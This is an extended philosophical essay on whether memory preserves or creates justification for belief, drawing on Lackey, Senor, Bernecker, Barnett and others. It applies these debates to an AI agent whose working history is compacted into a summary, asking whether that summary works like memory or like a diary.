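Arthur's Aunt Lola, who is generally reliable, tells him that their city's mayor has been taking bribes. She heard it from the mayor's secretary, who is also reliable, but she doesn't tell Arthur her source. He believes her, and the story is true. But the local media are covering up for the mayor, and every newspaper and news broadcast reports that the accusations are false. Arthur and Lola pay no attention to the news, so they never come across the denials. Eventually the whole city learns about the bribes and the false reports, but Arthur and Lola miss this news too. Arthur still believes what his aunt told him, with no more evidence than he had when she told him.

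Lackey concludes that Arthur did not know about the bribes at first but knows now. At first he had what she calls a normative defeater, something a person should believe but doesn't, and that counts against a belief she holds. If Arthur had paid even minimal attention to the news, he would have believed the denials. Now that the cover-up is public, he would learn that the denials were false if he paid the same minimal attention, so nothing he ought to believe counts against Lola's story.

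Nora's case involves a defeater that she actually believes. She is careful about accepting what people tell her, but two college friends have convinced her that atheists are unreliable. She knows that another friend, Calvin, is an atheist. He is also an excellent source of information, and she has every reason to think him competent and sincere. One day after class he tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Caught off guard, she believes him without thinking of his atheism or her opinion of atheists. Several years later she has forgotten that opinion and no longer holds it. She still believes that Hitler was raised a Christian, solely because Calvin told her.

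According to Lackey, Nora's belief was unjustified in college because she also believed something that counted strongly against it. She no longer holds that second belief, and Calvin was reliable all along, so Lackey concludes that Nora's belief has become justified and that she now knows something she didn't know in college. Senor observes that the case depends on Nora having merely forgotten her prejudice. If she had changed her mind after meeting a dozen reliable atheists, she would have new evidence, and the principle would allow her belief to improve.

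In Arthur's case, memory only keeps his belief in place while the newspapers change around him. Frise, in *Reliabilism's Memory Loss*, notes that something other than memory removes the defeater. If Lackey is right about Arthur, the principle is false, but it would be strange to credit his memory with the warrant. In Nora's case, forgetting removes the obstacle, and forgetting at least happens in memory. An agent's summary can resemble these cases because compaction can also keep a claim while losing what counted against it, as with the test count, and can add or drop details.

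### Does a forgotten defeater still count?

Lackey expected preservationists to say that Nora's defeater is still there in some form. She answers that it can't be a belief that counts against Calvin's claim, because Nora no longer has that belief. It also can't be something Nora ought to believe, because her low opinion of atheists was unjustified when she held it, so she has no obligation to hold it now.

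Senor replies that this assumes a defeater must exist now to count now, which a preservationist has no reason to accept. He no longer remembers where he learned that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater, but his belief still seems justified, and preservationists attribute that justification to the forgotten source. If forgotten evidence can still support a belief, he argues, a past defeater can still undermine one. Nora still doesn't know, because she didn't know originally and nothing has since improved her position.

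Senor offers an analogy for Arthur's case. Smith has $25,000 and wants a car at that price, but a 10% sales tax leaves him $2,500 short. The contract lets buyers pay the tax directly to the local assessor within a week. Smith chooses this option but doesn't intend to pay, expecting that nobody will notice or pursue him. Two months later the city repeals the tax. Smith could now buy the same car legitimately with the same money, but that does not excuse the purchase he made. Similarly, Arthur could now form the belief legitimately, but the belief he has is the one he formed while the denials were everywhere.

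Suppose that after the cover-up comes out, Lola forgets that she has already told Arthur about the mayor and tells him again. Smith could legitimately buy the car after the repeal, so by analogy Arthur can presumably now come to know about the bribes from his aunt. Yet he has heard the same sentence from the same person, and he is still ignorant of the news. Senor could accept this, because being told again is a fresh source of justification, but it is hard to believe that the repetition makes the difference between ignorance and knowledge. Smith also still owes the city money, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent is for Arthur, now that the reports he ignored have turned out to be false and everyone else has stopped believing them.

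Lackey (2007), in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source*, defends her verdicts against Senor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she answers that forgetting evidence and forgetting defeaters can affect justification differently, so our judgment about the Lincoln case may not bear on Nora's.

The effects might plausibly differ because Senor's belief about Lincoln still comes from a reliable teacher or book, whatever he has forgotten, and that connection with the facts may be what justifies it. Nora's prejudice never had such a connection. It counted against her belief only because it is unreasonable to accept something from a source one thinks is bad, and she no longer thinks Calvin is a bad source.

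But this explanation works only because Nora's defeater was a prejudice. Suppose instead that a trustworthy friend had honestly but mistakenly warned her that Calvin liked to invent stories about dictators. She would then have had a good reason to doubt him. Lackey could no longer say that Nora should not believe the defeater, because the only thing wrong with her present position is that she forgot a warning she should have heeded. Senor's view is much more attractive here, because Nora was careless in believing Calvin, and it would be odd if a second lapse, forgetting the warning, gave her belief warrant.

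Senor has the opposite difficulty with the original case, where he has to say that an opinion Nora no longer holds, and never had good reason to hold, still prevents her from being justified. He mentions in passing that such a belief might not defeat knowledge, but he accepts for the sake of argument that it does. If it doesn't, Nora knew from the start, so her case is not a counterexample to preservationism.

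Lackey also argues, as Richard Feldman and Earl Conee did before her, that a person who knows she is generally careful about what she believes has some support for whatever she remembers, even if she can't say where it came from and has forgotten a defeater for it. This fits Nora, who is careful about testimony. But her knowledge of her own carefulness is further evidence. If that knowledge justifies her belief, she isn't relying on memory alone, and her case is compatible with the principle Lackey attacks. The argument also justifies too much. Owens's man who convinced himself of Hitler's death because he needed the comfort may be careful about most things. If he has forgotten how he came by this belief, he has the same support for it as for his other beliefs.

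Philosophers remain divided about forgotten defeat in general. Feldman and McGrath both argue that someone who has lost her reason for doubt may be left only with reasons to believe, or at least with no reason to stop. Alexander Jackson and Fabrice Teroni disagree. Jackson summarises his view as "garbage in, garbage out", and Teroni argues that seeming to remember something explains why a person is inclined to judge it true, but not why the judgment is justified. Sinan Dogramaci thinks we criticise people's beliefs to encourage trustworthy testimony, and that criticism can't do this for someone who has forgotten how she formed her belief. He concludes that we are mistaken to call such a belief unjustified. This doesn't seem to follow, because a criticism can be correct even if it is useless to the person who receives it.

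Nora's case therefore won't persuade anyone who already thinks that a belief's history can count against it. But Senor's comparison with forgotten evidence doesn't require us to accept that view. His position is consistent. His best argument for it is that good and bad history should count equally, and this argument is weakest when the bad history was only a prejudice.

### Restoring justification and creating it

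Senor's other reply would hold even if Lackey were right about both cases. He asks what a source has to do to count as creating justification, and takes perception as the model. A visitor to a museum sees a piece of parchment that looks red and believes it is red. According to the card beside it, a red lamp lights the display. In fact the card is from yesterday's exhibit and the light is ordinary white light, but the visitor can't know this, so he is no longer justified in believing the parchment is red.

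His eyesight gave him prima facie justification, which is all eyesight can give, and that would have been enough if he had not read the card. Whether his belief is also justified overall depends on things perception can't affect, such as misplaced cards. Senor concludes that a source is creative if it supplies prima facie justification, and that we can't require more of perception or of memory.

To show that memory is creative, then, Lackey would need a belief that has no prima facie justification when a person forms it but gains some by being stored. But Lola's word gave Arthur prima facie justification from the start, and Calvin's word did the same for Nora. In each case, a defeater kept the belief from being justified overall until the defeater was gone. Senor adds that no case with this pattern could show that memory is creative, because the pattern requires a belief that would have been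 justified from the beginning without the defeater.

This seems right, and it limits what Lackey's cases can show. Nora's prima facie justification came from Calvin, not from her memory, so her case is compatible with anti-generativism. It counts only against the separate claim that unjustified beliefs stay unjustified in memory, which someone could give up while keeping anti-generativism.

Bernecker (2010) takes roughly this position in *Précis of memory*, though he calls it a moderate form of generativism. He accepts that memory can make a belief justified by removing a defeater, but says that it "cannot bring about new elements of justification". If the original belief had no potential to be justified, memory cannot supply it. Bernecker and Senor partly disagree about the word "source". Uncovering a lamp brightens a room without producing any light, and one can call that a source of brightness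 or not. Their disagreement about Nora is more than verbal, though, because it affects whether she may now repeat what Calvin told her.

### Details first noticed in memory

Lackey's third kind of case involves no defeater. Clifford drives to work past some roadworks while thinking about something else. He takes in the scene and stores it in memory as something like an image, but he forms no belief about it. Later a friend asks whether there are roadworks on that road. Clifford pictures the drive and realises that there are. Lackey says that Clifford now knows this from memory, although he didn't know it before, because he didn't believe it.

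Clifford's case looks like a better answer to Senor than Arthur's or Nora's. Clifford had no earlier belief that could have been justified, and now he has a belief with prima facie justification. As Frise quotes her, Lackey holds that memory "reliably stored the raw materials" from such a person's experience and then formed from them a belief that is justified both prima facie and overall.

Senor deliberately set these cases aside. He thinks it obvious that people can form new, justified beliefs by recalling what they saw, and that memory is creative in that sense. But he denies that Lackey has shown memory improving a belief a person already has. He thinks there are other cases of such improvement, but that a careful statement of preservationism can allow for them.

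Jordi Fernández is less willing to accept the driver as a case of memory creating justification. In *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (The Brains Blog, 2019), he argues that the driver lacked a justified belief at the time only because he had not formed a belief, and that forming one is all that has changed. On this view, memory has produced a new belief but not the justification for it.

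Bernecker makes the point more exact by distinguishing propositional from doxastic justification. Like the juror who disliked the defendant's face, Clifford had good reasons that he did not use. He had just seen the roadworks, but he formed no belief about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernecker concludes that perception had already supplied the propositional justification, and that memory adds doxastic justification by giving Clifford a belief based on what he saw.

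Lackey's principle concerns justified beliefs, and the case of Clifford refutes it as it stands. But a preservationist can easily repair it by saying that memory justifies a person's belief only if she already had justification for that belief from another source, whether or not she used that justification. Clifford meets this condition, and so do Arthur and Nora if prima facie justification is enough.

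The repair depends on Clifford's having had the reason while he was driving. If a passenger had asked about the roadworks as they went by, he could probably have answered at once, so it is natural to say he had a reason he wasn't using. But a person may pay so little attention to some details that she could not have reported them at the time, even if asked directly, and can do so only after going over the scene in memory. It is less clear that she had a reason to believe them during the experience. Perception supplied the information in both cases. Whether it also supplied a reason depends on how available information has to be to count as one, and Bernecker's distinction doesn't settle that.

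### Content that memory adds

In the driver's case, memory stores something that the person later comes to believe. In *Generative memory*, Michaelian (2011) thinks this still treats memory too much like a storehouse. He argues that memory often supplies part of what a person comes to believe, and that she can be justified in believing that part too.

Michaelian's central example is boundary extension. People who have looked at a picture of a scene tend to remember seeing more of the scene than the picture contained. On one explanation, the mind automatically retrieves information about how such a scene is likely to continue and builds it into the memory. According to Michaelian, the extra content enters while the viewer is forming the memory. It isn't in her initial sensory representation, and she doesn't infer it from a belief about what is in front of her.

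Memory also adds content at the moment of recall. A person who remembers a scene usually believes she saw it rather than dreamed or imagined it, but memories aren't stored with an infallible label of their source. On the theory Michaelian adopts, the mind infers the source from features of the memory. For example, memories of things people have seen usually contain more visual detail than memories of things they have imagined, so a detailed memory probably came from experience. But someone who imagined a scene very vividly may later remember it as real, and Michaelian thinks this is how a generally reliable process produces some false memories.

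He combines this psychology with reliabilism, which needs a complication for processes that start from beliefs. Sound reasoning from false premises often ends in falsehood, but that isn't the fault of the reasoning. So, in Frise's statement of the theory, there are two ways for a belief to be justified:

- it comes from a process that does not start from beliefs and that is reliable; or
- it comes from a process that starts from beliefs, all of them justified, and that usually leads to truth when those beliefs are true.

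When memory stores a belief and returns it years later, the later belief is justified if the earlier one was, so memory preserves justification without creating any. But when memory forms a belief from a stored experience, the belief is justified if the process is reliable, including any content that memory added. A woman who remembers a little more of a garden than she saw can be justified in believing that the extra part was there.

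Whether memory can create warrant depends on its reliability, which Michaelian includes in his definition of remembering. A person remembers something only if it is true, it comes to her through a reliable memory system, and what she now represents does not go too far beyond what she stored or originally represented, though he admits that there is no precise line. These conditions ensure that genuine remembering is reliable, but someone deciding whether to trust an apparent memory can't tell just from having it whether she has met them.

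The other mistake would be to infer that the details memory adds are reliable because memory as a whole is reliable. Suppose someone remembers 100 details of a scene, 95 that they saw and five that memory added. If all 95 of the first group and two of the five are correct, then 97 of the 100 details are right, but any particular added detail is more likely to be wrong than right. Michaelian argues that construction normally helps memory get things right and that the errors psychologists study are exceptions. But to justify a belief in an added detail, he needs the process of adding such details to be reliable, and its reliability probably varies with the scene. In Fernández's example of a row of rubbish bins against a picket fence, the fence very likely continues as the person remembers it. A crowded street would be harder to extend correctly.

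Fernández accepts that the person may be justified in believing in the extra piece of fence, but he objects that, if so, she was already justified for the same reason when she looked at the scene. The regular pattern of the fence made it likely then, too, that there was more of it. This resembles Bernecker's point about the driver. Michaelian can reply that, for a reliabilist, only beliefs produced by a reliable process are justified, and no process had yet produced this belief when she was looking at the fence. That is a good reply about doxastic justification, but it is less convincing about propositional justification, because she could have reliably inferred on the spot that the fence went on.

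Fernández has his own argument that memory creates justification, which is meant to avoid this difficulty. On his view, a memory of an event also represents its own origin. A man's memory of a storm, for example, represents that it comes from his having perceived the storm. His experience at the time could not have represented this, because the memory did not exist yet and he had no way of knowing that he would have it. So memory justifies him in believing something that no earlier source justified him in believing. This may well be true, but the new belief is about his memory, and it gives him no more reason than he had before to believe anything about the storm. People also often seem to remember an event without thinking about what caused the memory.

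Frise argues that reliabilists are committed to a much stronger conclusion than Michaelian's, namely that memory can create justification for any unjustified belief it stores. Suppose a woman believes, out of pure optimism, that she shut the garden gate this morning. Her memory keeps the belief, which remains unjustified. Then she thinks back over leaving the house, and her memory reconstructs the scene with the gate shut. This reconstruction would have been enough to make her believe she shut the gate even if she hadn't already believed it. Her belief now has a second cause, which is reliable and doesn't start from her optimistic belief, so according to reliabilism it is justified.

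In this example, a preservationist will point out that she saw the gate in the morning and may have had a good reason all along. But reliabilists such as Senor and Alvin Goldman have wanted to claim more. Goldman holds that memory transmits a belief's lack of justification just as it transmits justification, and one of his main arguments for reliabilism is that it respects a belief's history. If Frise is right, reliabilism can let a reliable recollection override a bad history, which weakens that argument. Frise thinks the extreme conclusion counts against a traditional reason for being a reliabilist, and he does not recommend accepting it.

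### Remembering less, and being right more often

Michaelian's cases depend on memory adding something. Bernecker and Grundmann (2019), in *Knowledge From Forgetting*, argue that memory can also create justification by leaving something out. A vague belief is often more likely to be true than the precise one it replaces, so a person who forgets some detail may end up with a better belief than the one she started with.

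In their example, Jim is waiting for a film in a large, oddly shaped cinema. He counts the seats in the front row, counts the rows, and multiplies. The light is poor, so he may have miscounted, and he has no good reason to assume that every row is as long as the first. He gets 660, which by luck is exactly right. A few weeks later he has forgotten the number but remembers that the cinema has more than 500 seats.

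Jim's original belief was true, but he could very easily have been wrong, so it was neither justified nor knowledge. His later belief that there were more than 500 seats was less fragile, because he would still have formed it, and been right, if he had miscounted a little or some rows had been shorter. Bernecker and Grundmann say that memory, by omitting some of what it stored, as it often does, has produced a justified belief from unjustified beliefs alone. If they are right, this goes further than Nora's case, because her belief had prima facie justification from the beginning and Jim's is supposed to have had none.

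The newer claim also goes further than Bernecker did in 2010, when he denied that memory could justify a belief that had no justificatory potential to begin with. In *Remembering Memory*, Bernecker (2025) endorses the newer claim and presents it as a consequence of his view that a person can remember something without being justified in believing it. That view implies that memory can carry an unjustified belief forward, but showing that memory can improve one takes a further argument, which comes from reliabilism, as the 2019 paper acknowledges.

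As Frise states reliabilism, a process that starts from a belief can justify its result only if the starting belief was justified, and Jim's was not. So the safety of the step from "660" to "more than 500" isn't enough to justify his later belief. That belief is justified only if we assess the whole sequence, from the rough count to the faded memory, by how often such sequences lead to true beliefs. Counting roughly and then remembering only the approximate size may well be reliable, but then the justification comes partly from the counting.

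Perception may deserve nearly all the credit for the warrant. Suppose that Jim's rough counts usually come within a fifth of the correct number. If he counts 660 seats, the true number is probably between 550 and 825. His count is poor evidence that there are exactly 660 seats but very good evidence that there are more than 500. Jim had this evidence while he was sitting in the cinema, and if he had been more cautious, he could justifiably have concluded then that it had more than 500 seats. Bernecker said that perception had already supplied the propositional justification in the case of the unattended details, and the same seems true here. Jim overstated what his count had shown him, and forgetting happened to remove the overstatement.

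Bernecker and Grundmann can still say that Jim's belief improved without his learning anything new or reconsidering what he had done. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks that memory can only preserve or lower a belief's standing. The improvement depends, however, on which part Jim forgets. Suppose he had been careful and had believed only that there were 660 seats if every row was as long as the first. If he later forgot the condition and remembered the number, his belief would be simpler but bolder, and less likely to be true.

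## Time-slice views and the diary comparison: a summary as fresh evidence

Burge and Lackey both hold that a belief's origin still matters years later. Burge thinks memory preserves the warrant the belief began with, and Lackey thinks Nora knows how Hitler was raised partly because the friend who told her was reliable. On a third view, the origin no longer matters once the agent has forgotten it. Compaction ends the agent's old belief about the date format, and the agent forms a new belief with the same content when it reads its summary. On this view, only the agent's present evidence supports the new belief, chiefly its evidence that summaries like this one are accurate.

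Philosophers have reached conclusions of this kind in two ways. Some hold that only what is true of a person now can justify her beliefs, even when she is remembering. Barnett thinks memory keeps a person's original reasons for a belief, but the notes she writes for herself do not.

### Only the present counts

According to a time-slice view, justification at a moment depends only on how things are at that moment. *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, a recent defence of the view, allows that the past matters indirectly. If you learned something last year and memory has left you with evidence for it today, your past learning has affected what you may believe now, but only today's evidence justifies the belief.

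In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) argue for the closely related claim that people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things to the same extent. They support it with pairs of cases. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and believe that the day is very warm, because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, and only then is his belief better justified than Ray's. In another pair, an expert and a novice get the same look at a bird, but only the expert is justified in believing it is a woodpecker. In each pair, the difference in justification comes with a mental difference. Feldman and Conee admit that a handful of examples can't prove there are no exceptions.

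In Alvin Goldman's example of forgotten evidence, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she learned it. Feldman and Conee say that her present state of mind can justify her belief, either through the vividness and confidence of her recollection or through her background beliefs, including the belief that her memory is usually right about such things. They doubt that her belief would be justified without any such support.

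Goldman then changes the source to the *National Inquirer*, which he assumes is unreliable, and concludes that Sally's belief is unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that it is justified but isn't knowledge, because she is right only by luck. In their example, she also believes that peas are healthy, which she learned from the *Times*, and she has forgotten both sources. They say the two beliefs are "on a par" from her present perspective, and it would be completely unreasonable to give up one and keep the other.

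The support for an entry then depends on the agent's current reasons to trust its summaries. Suppose the agent in the running example has reason to think that 95% of entries are correct, and no reason to think that entries about files are more accurate than entries about tests. Before compaction, it was almost certain of the file path because it had seen it in a folder listing, and it had little reason to trust the test count from the outdated build. After compaction, it has the same fairly good support for both. Treating the summary as fresh evidence therefore leaves its belief about the path a little weaker than before, but its belief about the count much stronger.

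Many philosophers find that result hard to accept, and an example from Thomas Kelly shows why. Two diners want to leave a 20% tip. The first has a bill of $15.50, calculates a tenth of it as $1.55, and doubles that to get $3.10. The second has a bill of $13.50 and should get $2.70, but makes a mistake and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the amount of the bill. They are now alike in every relevant mental respect, and each believes that 20% of the bill is $3.10. Kelly thinks only the first diner is justified, so some theory on which justification depends on the past must be right. In his chapter *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology*, he also argues that Conee and Feldman's attempt to account for memory without appealing to the past fails.

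*About Time* responds that nobody thinks a diner who is about to calculate the answer correctly is already justified in believing it. If the future can't justify a belief now, there ought to be some explanation of why the past can. The natural explanation is that past beliefs cause present ones and future beliefs don't, but *About Time* replies that nobody has shown why justification should travel only in the direction of causation.

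But there is a fairly good reason why it should. A person's reason for a belief helps explain why she has it, and a calculation she hasn't made yet can't explain what she believes now. *About Time* partly allows for this, because it restricts the time-slice view to propositional justification and accepts that whether a person bases her belief on her good reasons may depend on how the belief came about. Owens's main claim is about what sustains a belief, so this concession removes some of the disagreement. But a belief can't be based on good reasons unless the person has some, and the two sides still disagree about whether a trial that is no longer in the agent's context is among the reasons the agent has.

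### Smith and his newly created twin

Frise makes the same point against preservationism with a stranger example. Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago. At noon today it is still stored in his memory, but he has forgotten all his evidence for or against it and has learned nothing new that bears on it directly. At that moment, a second man pops into existence with the same experiences, beliefs and dispositions, so he seems to remember a past he never had.

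Preservationism itself implies that Smith's belief is prima facie justified. It implies nothing about the twin, who had no earlier belief to preserve. If a preservationist says the twin's belief is unjustified, then two people with identical minds differ in justification, although the twin has reasoned no worse than Smith and has merely been deceived. If she says it is justified, something other than preservation must justify it, and Smith presumably has that too. Frise's candidate comes from Conee and Feldman, who later proposed that being disposed to recall something as known is enough to justify a stored belief prima facie. Smith and the twin both have that disposition.

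A reliabilist might reply that the twin's beliefs come from an unreliable process. Frise answers that we can change the story so that whatever created the twin usually produces true beliefs about the past and happened to fail this time. Huemer replies instead that a person can't have a stored belief that he has never consciously held, so the twin has no stored beliefs when he appears. But memory often alters what it stores, and Frise points out that people seem to believe the altered versions without ever having consciously endorsed them.

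The example doesn't refute preservationism, which says only that a good past is enough for prima facie justification. Other things could be enough too. But if seeming to know something justifies the twin, it's unclear what Smith's forgotten evidence adds to his own justification, though it may still affect whether he knows.

A preservationist could also reply that Smith and his twin differ in a way that matters. Barnett, in *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, describes a "diachronic" internalism, on which justification depends on a person's past mental states as well as her present ones. Smith has past mental states, which his twin lacks. This makes the preservationist's position consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the twin is just as reasonable as Smith.

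### A forged summary

Frise's example needs a miracle to produce Smith's twin, but an engineer could produce an agent's twin by copying text. Suppose she gives the summary from the running example to a second agent that runs on the same model, along with the same fixed prompt and latest output, so that the two inputs match word for word. The second agent has never worked on anything. In its program, there is no file at the recorded path, and the change to the date format is harmless. The model will respond to both inputs in the same way, apart from any randomness in how it chooses its words, and neither agent can tell which of the two it is.

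On Feldman and Conee's view, the two agents are equally justified in believing that the date-format change causes the failures, provided that their minds contain nothing beyond what the model and its input determine. The first agent may also know this, but the second can't, because its belief is false. Even if the change did cause the failures in the second program, the second agent would have a justified true belief without knowledge, like Sally with her tabloid.

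Preservationists can distinguish the agents. If a summary can preserve beliefs, the first agent's belief still has the support of the scratch-copy trial, while the second agent's has no earlier support to keep. Owens would consider the second agent blameless but unjustified, like the man who misremembers his car's registration. Reliabilists have to decide which process to assess. Accepting whatever summary appears in the context may be very reliable if forgeries are rare, in which case both beliefs are justified, but accepting summaries that this engineer typed in is not reliable at all.

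These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because people use "justified" in two senses. McGrath, in *The justification of memory beliefs*, distinguishes a belief's historical justification from a person's justification for retaining it, and notes that these debates usually conflate the two. The agents are equally reasonable in retaining their beliefs, since neither has any sign that something is wrong, but only the first agent's belief has historical justification. An engineer who could see both histories would rightly rely on the first agent's conclusion and discard the second's, even if she couldn't fault the second agent.

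### The detective and his diary

The time-slice view treats human memory and agents' summaries alike. Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that this is a mistake about memory. In his example, a detective examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed the murder. Later he tells the chief of police it was Plum, without going over the clues in his mind. Whether the detective is justified still depends on how good the clues were. The chief doesn't know the clues, so whether he is justified depends on his own reasons for trusting the detective.

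In a sequel set years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion. He finds his old diary and reads that Plum did it. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the chief's position. He has learned that someone once wrote this down, and he needs some reason, or at least a default right, to think that the writer was reliable.

Barnett's argument about testimony is the one about Sherlock and Clouseau, and its steps can be set out exactly. Call what Sherlock tells you $p$ and what Clouseau tells you $q$. Suppose that Sherlock's good reasons justify your belief in $p$, and that Clouseau's lack of them leaves your belief in $q$ unjustified. Write $O$ for "you ought", $B$ for believing and $W$ for withholding belief. Barnett then reasons as follows:

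1. If you ought not to believe $q$, you ought to withhold belief from it: $O(\neg Bq) \rightarrow O(Wq)$.
2. You ought not to believe $p$ while withholding belief from $q$, since you have no reason to trust one man more than the other: $O(\neg(Bp \wedge Wq))$.
3. Obligations add up and can't contradict one another, so it can't be that you ought to believe $p$ and also ought to withhold belief from $q$: $\neg(O(Bp) \wedge O(Wq))$.
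4. So it can't be that you ought to believe $p$ and ought not to believe $q$: $\neg(O(Bp) \wedge O(\neg Bq))$.

If a justified belief is one you ought to hold, the last line contradicts the supposition. Some philosophers say only that you may hold it. Barnett thinks the argument still works on their view. Someone who says that Clouseau's word can't justify belief must still say that withholding belief is the only justified response to it, and it seems irrational to withhold belief from Clouseau while believing Sherlock.

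An externalist can reject the argument by denying that justified beliefs must be rational from the believer's point of view. Barnett replies that most externalists don't want to go that far. They usually accept that a person's reasons for doubting a source can remove her justification, however reliable the source is, so they already accept that justification depends partly on her point of view.

He argues that memory is different. Suppose that on Monday you came to believe $p$ for good reasons, and on Tuesday you came to believe $q$ for bad ones. On Wednesday you have forgotten nothing, but you aren't thinking about the reasons for either belief. Quite plausibly, your belief in $p$ is justified and your belief in $q$ isn't. You still have the bad reasons for $q$, so you are in a position to see that they are bad and give up the belief.

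If you had written $p$ and $q$ in a diary, forgotten both, and later read the entries without reading the reasons beside them, you would have no such basis for treating them differently. Having written both entries yourself makes no difference. Some people have suggested to Barnett that it does, because you have only yourself to blame if an entry is bad, but he answers that it would still be irrational to believe one and not the other.

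His explanation is that reasons justify a belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. A detective who stops thinking about the case over lunch still believes that Plum is guilty, and for the same reasons. When he recalls the conclusion afterwards, he recalls a belief he has held all along on the basis of the clues. The detective with the diary has to start believing it again, and his reason is now the diary entry.

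### Is compaction more like memory or more like a diary?

Several features of compaction bear on the comparison, and they point in different directions.

| Feature of compaction | Closer to |
|---|---|
| The model receives the summary as text in its input | A diary, which the detective also has to read |
| Nothing else of the removed history is in the context | A diary, since the detective has lost his clues |
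| The agent does not choose to consult the summary | Memory, since people don't look up their own beliefs |
| The same model usually wrote the summary | Memory, since the conclusion came from the agent's own work |
| The summary replaces the history between one call and the next | Memory, since the agent is never without the information |

On Barnett's account, it matters little that the agent has no choice about reading its summary. If a nurse read the detective his diary every morning whether he liked it or not, he would still be learning about Plum from the diary. It also matters little that the agent wrote the summary itself, since the detective wrote his own diary.

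It seems more important that the summary is text in the model's input, but this argument may prove too much, because the uncompacted history is also text in the input. If reading a text always means acquiring a new belief from testimony, then the agent acquires its beliefs about the task afresh at every call, with or without compaction, and has no memory of its own work at all.

Barnett discusses a similar view of human beings, on which most of what we call memory lies outside the mind. Descartes thought that memories of what we have perceived are folds in the brain, which the immaterial mind must consult. Pollock doesn't posit an immaterial mind, but he limits a person's current reasons to what she is consciously thinking, and he cites evidence that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. On this view, by the end of a long argument she believes the earlier steps because she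 seems to remember them. Barnett finds this unattractive because people can hold a philosophical view for the same reasons for years while hardly ever thinking about those reasons.

The answer depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is a single call to the model, it never remembers anything about the task. If it is the whole loop, including the record that the software carries from call to call, a summary in that record may be part of the agent too. The second description better fits how people talk about agents that work for hours. It also makes the last row of the table important, because a belief that passes from the history into the summary without a break looks like one the agent has kept.

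Even then, Barnett's defence of memory would give the summary little support. He confines it to easy cases in which the person still has her evidence, and he says that forgotten evidence may force hard choices. Before compaction, the agent is in an easy case because the scratch-copy trial is in its context at every call. Its belief about the date format can rest on the trial whether or not its latest reasoning mentions it. Compaction removes the trial from the context. If the summary counts as memory, the agent is then in the position of someone who has forgotten her evidence, and Barnett doesn't claim that such a person keeps her original reasons.

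His argument about the two informants also seems to apply to her. Suppose the agent's summary states two conclusions in the same confident wording, one from a careful trial and one from a hunch, and omits the grounds for both. The agent can no longer identify and reject the bad reasons, as you could on Wednesday. If it would be irrational to believe Sherlock and not Clouseau, it seems equally irrational for the agent to keep one conclusion and drop the other, unless it has noticed that its summaries are better on some subjects. Feldman and Conee draw the same lesson from Sally's broccoli and peas. Barnett himself thinks this kind of reasoning applies less straightforwardly to forgotten evidence than Feldman supposed.

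### If testimony passes on warrant too

Burge and Owens can accept the comparison with a diary. Both hold that testimony can pass on warrant, so they can agree that a summary is a message from an earlier self and still maintain that it keeps some of its original support.

For Owens this is fairly simple, since a hearer's belief can rest on reasons that only the speaker has. Burge's position is more complicated because, as McGrath explains, he separates a hearer's "proprietary" warrant, which consists of her own entitlements and justifications for accepting what she is told, from an extended body of warrant that includes the speaker's. The extended body affects whether she knows, but she can be entitled to believe a speaker who had no warrant at all. Burge doesn't allow this for memory, where a belief that began without warrant stays without it.

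If McGrath reads Burge correctly, it matters whether we classify the summary as memory or testimony. For example, the summary records that 3 of 212 tests fail, but the agent lost its warrant for that claim before compaction. If the summary is memory, the agent still has no warrant for the claim. If the summary is testimony and Burge's Acceptance Principle covers it, the agent has its own entitlement to believe the claim, although it doesn't know that the claim is true. McGrath suggests that Burge could remove this difference by treating memory as he treats testimony.

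Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argues against the idea that testimony merely passes warrant along. Suppose John tells her that it is raining. If you ask for her justification, part of her answer will be that John said so. But if John shows her a mathematical proof and she works through it, she will justify her belief by going through the proof, without mentioning John. So John's having said that it is raining seems to be part of her reason for believing it, whereas in the mathematical case he only put her in a position to see the reasons for herself.

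Burge could say that hearing John causes her belief without being a reason for it. Malmgren accepts that this can happen. Suppose you know that there are seven boys in a room, and a hypnotist has arranged that your next belief, whatever it is, will make you believe that there are twelve children there. You then learn that there are five girls. This causes you to believe that there are twelve children, and it would have been a good reason to believe it, but it isn't your reason. Something has plainly gone wrong here, and it would be odd if people normally learned from one another in such a roundabout way.

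She thinks adults usually rely on an inference to the best explanation. They infer that John said it is raining because he believes it, and that he believes it because it is raining. Young children may move directly from "John said so" to "it is raining", but adults know too much about lies and mistakes to be entitled to do the same. In both cases, the belief starts from what John said.

Malmgren's main target was Burge's claim that testimony can give a hearer a priori knowledge, which Burge later gave up. Nothing an agent learns about a program's tests is a priori, but her account of a hearer's reasons still applies. After compaction, an agent asked to justify its claim about the date format can't go through the trial, as she could go through the proof, but it can cite the summary. To get from the summary to the claim, it needs something like her inference: the summary contains the sentence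 because the model that wrote it took the history to show this, and the history did show it. Either step can fail. An agent with evidence that summaries sometimes contain invented tasks, like her adult, can't simply take the text on trust.

Malmgren doesn't think the argument carries over to memory. She agrees with Burge that someone who uses an earlier step of a proof normally reasons from the step itself. An agent often seems to use its entries this way too, opening the file at the recorded path without any visible reasoning about summaries. But this is only weak evidence that it is remembering, because Malmgren also says that hearers make their inferences without conscious reasoning.

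### Notebooks as part of the mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can be part of a person's memory if she uses it the way other people use their memories. Barnett adapts their example. Otto has chronic memory loss and relies heavily on a diary. On Monday a trusted source tells him that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and the source's name. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he will look up the address but not check who gave it to him. Clark and Chalmers would say that on Tuesday Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street, although the information is only in his diary.

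Barnett doubts this, but he works out what would follow. Otto's reason on Tuesday can't be that the diary contains the address, since he hasn't looked. More plausibly, he still believes the address is right because his source told him. If so, the diary has kept his reason as well as his belief, and looking up the address on Wednesday doesn't give him a new reason. If Otto's mind extends to the diary, his position is like that of someone who remembers.

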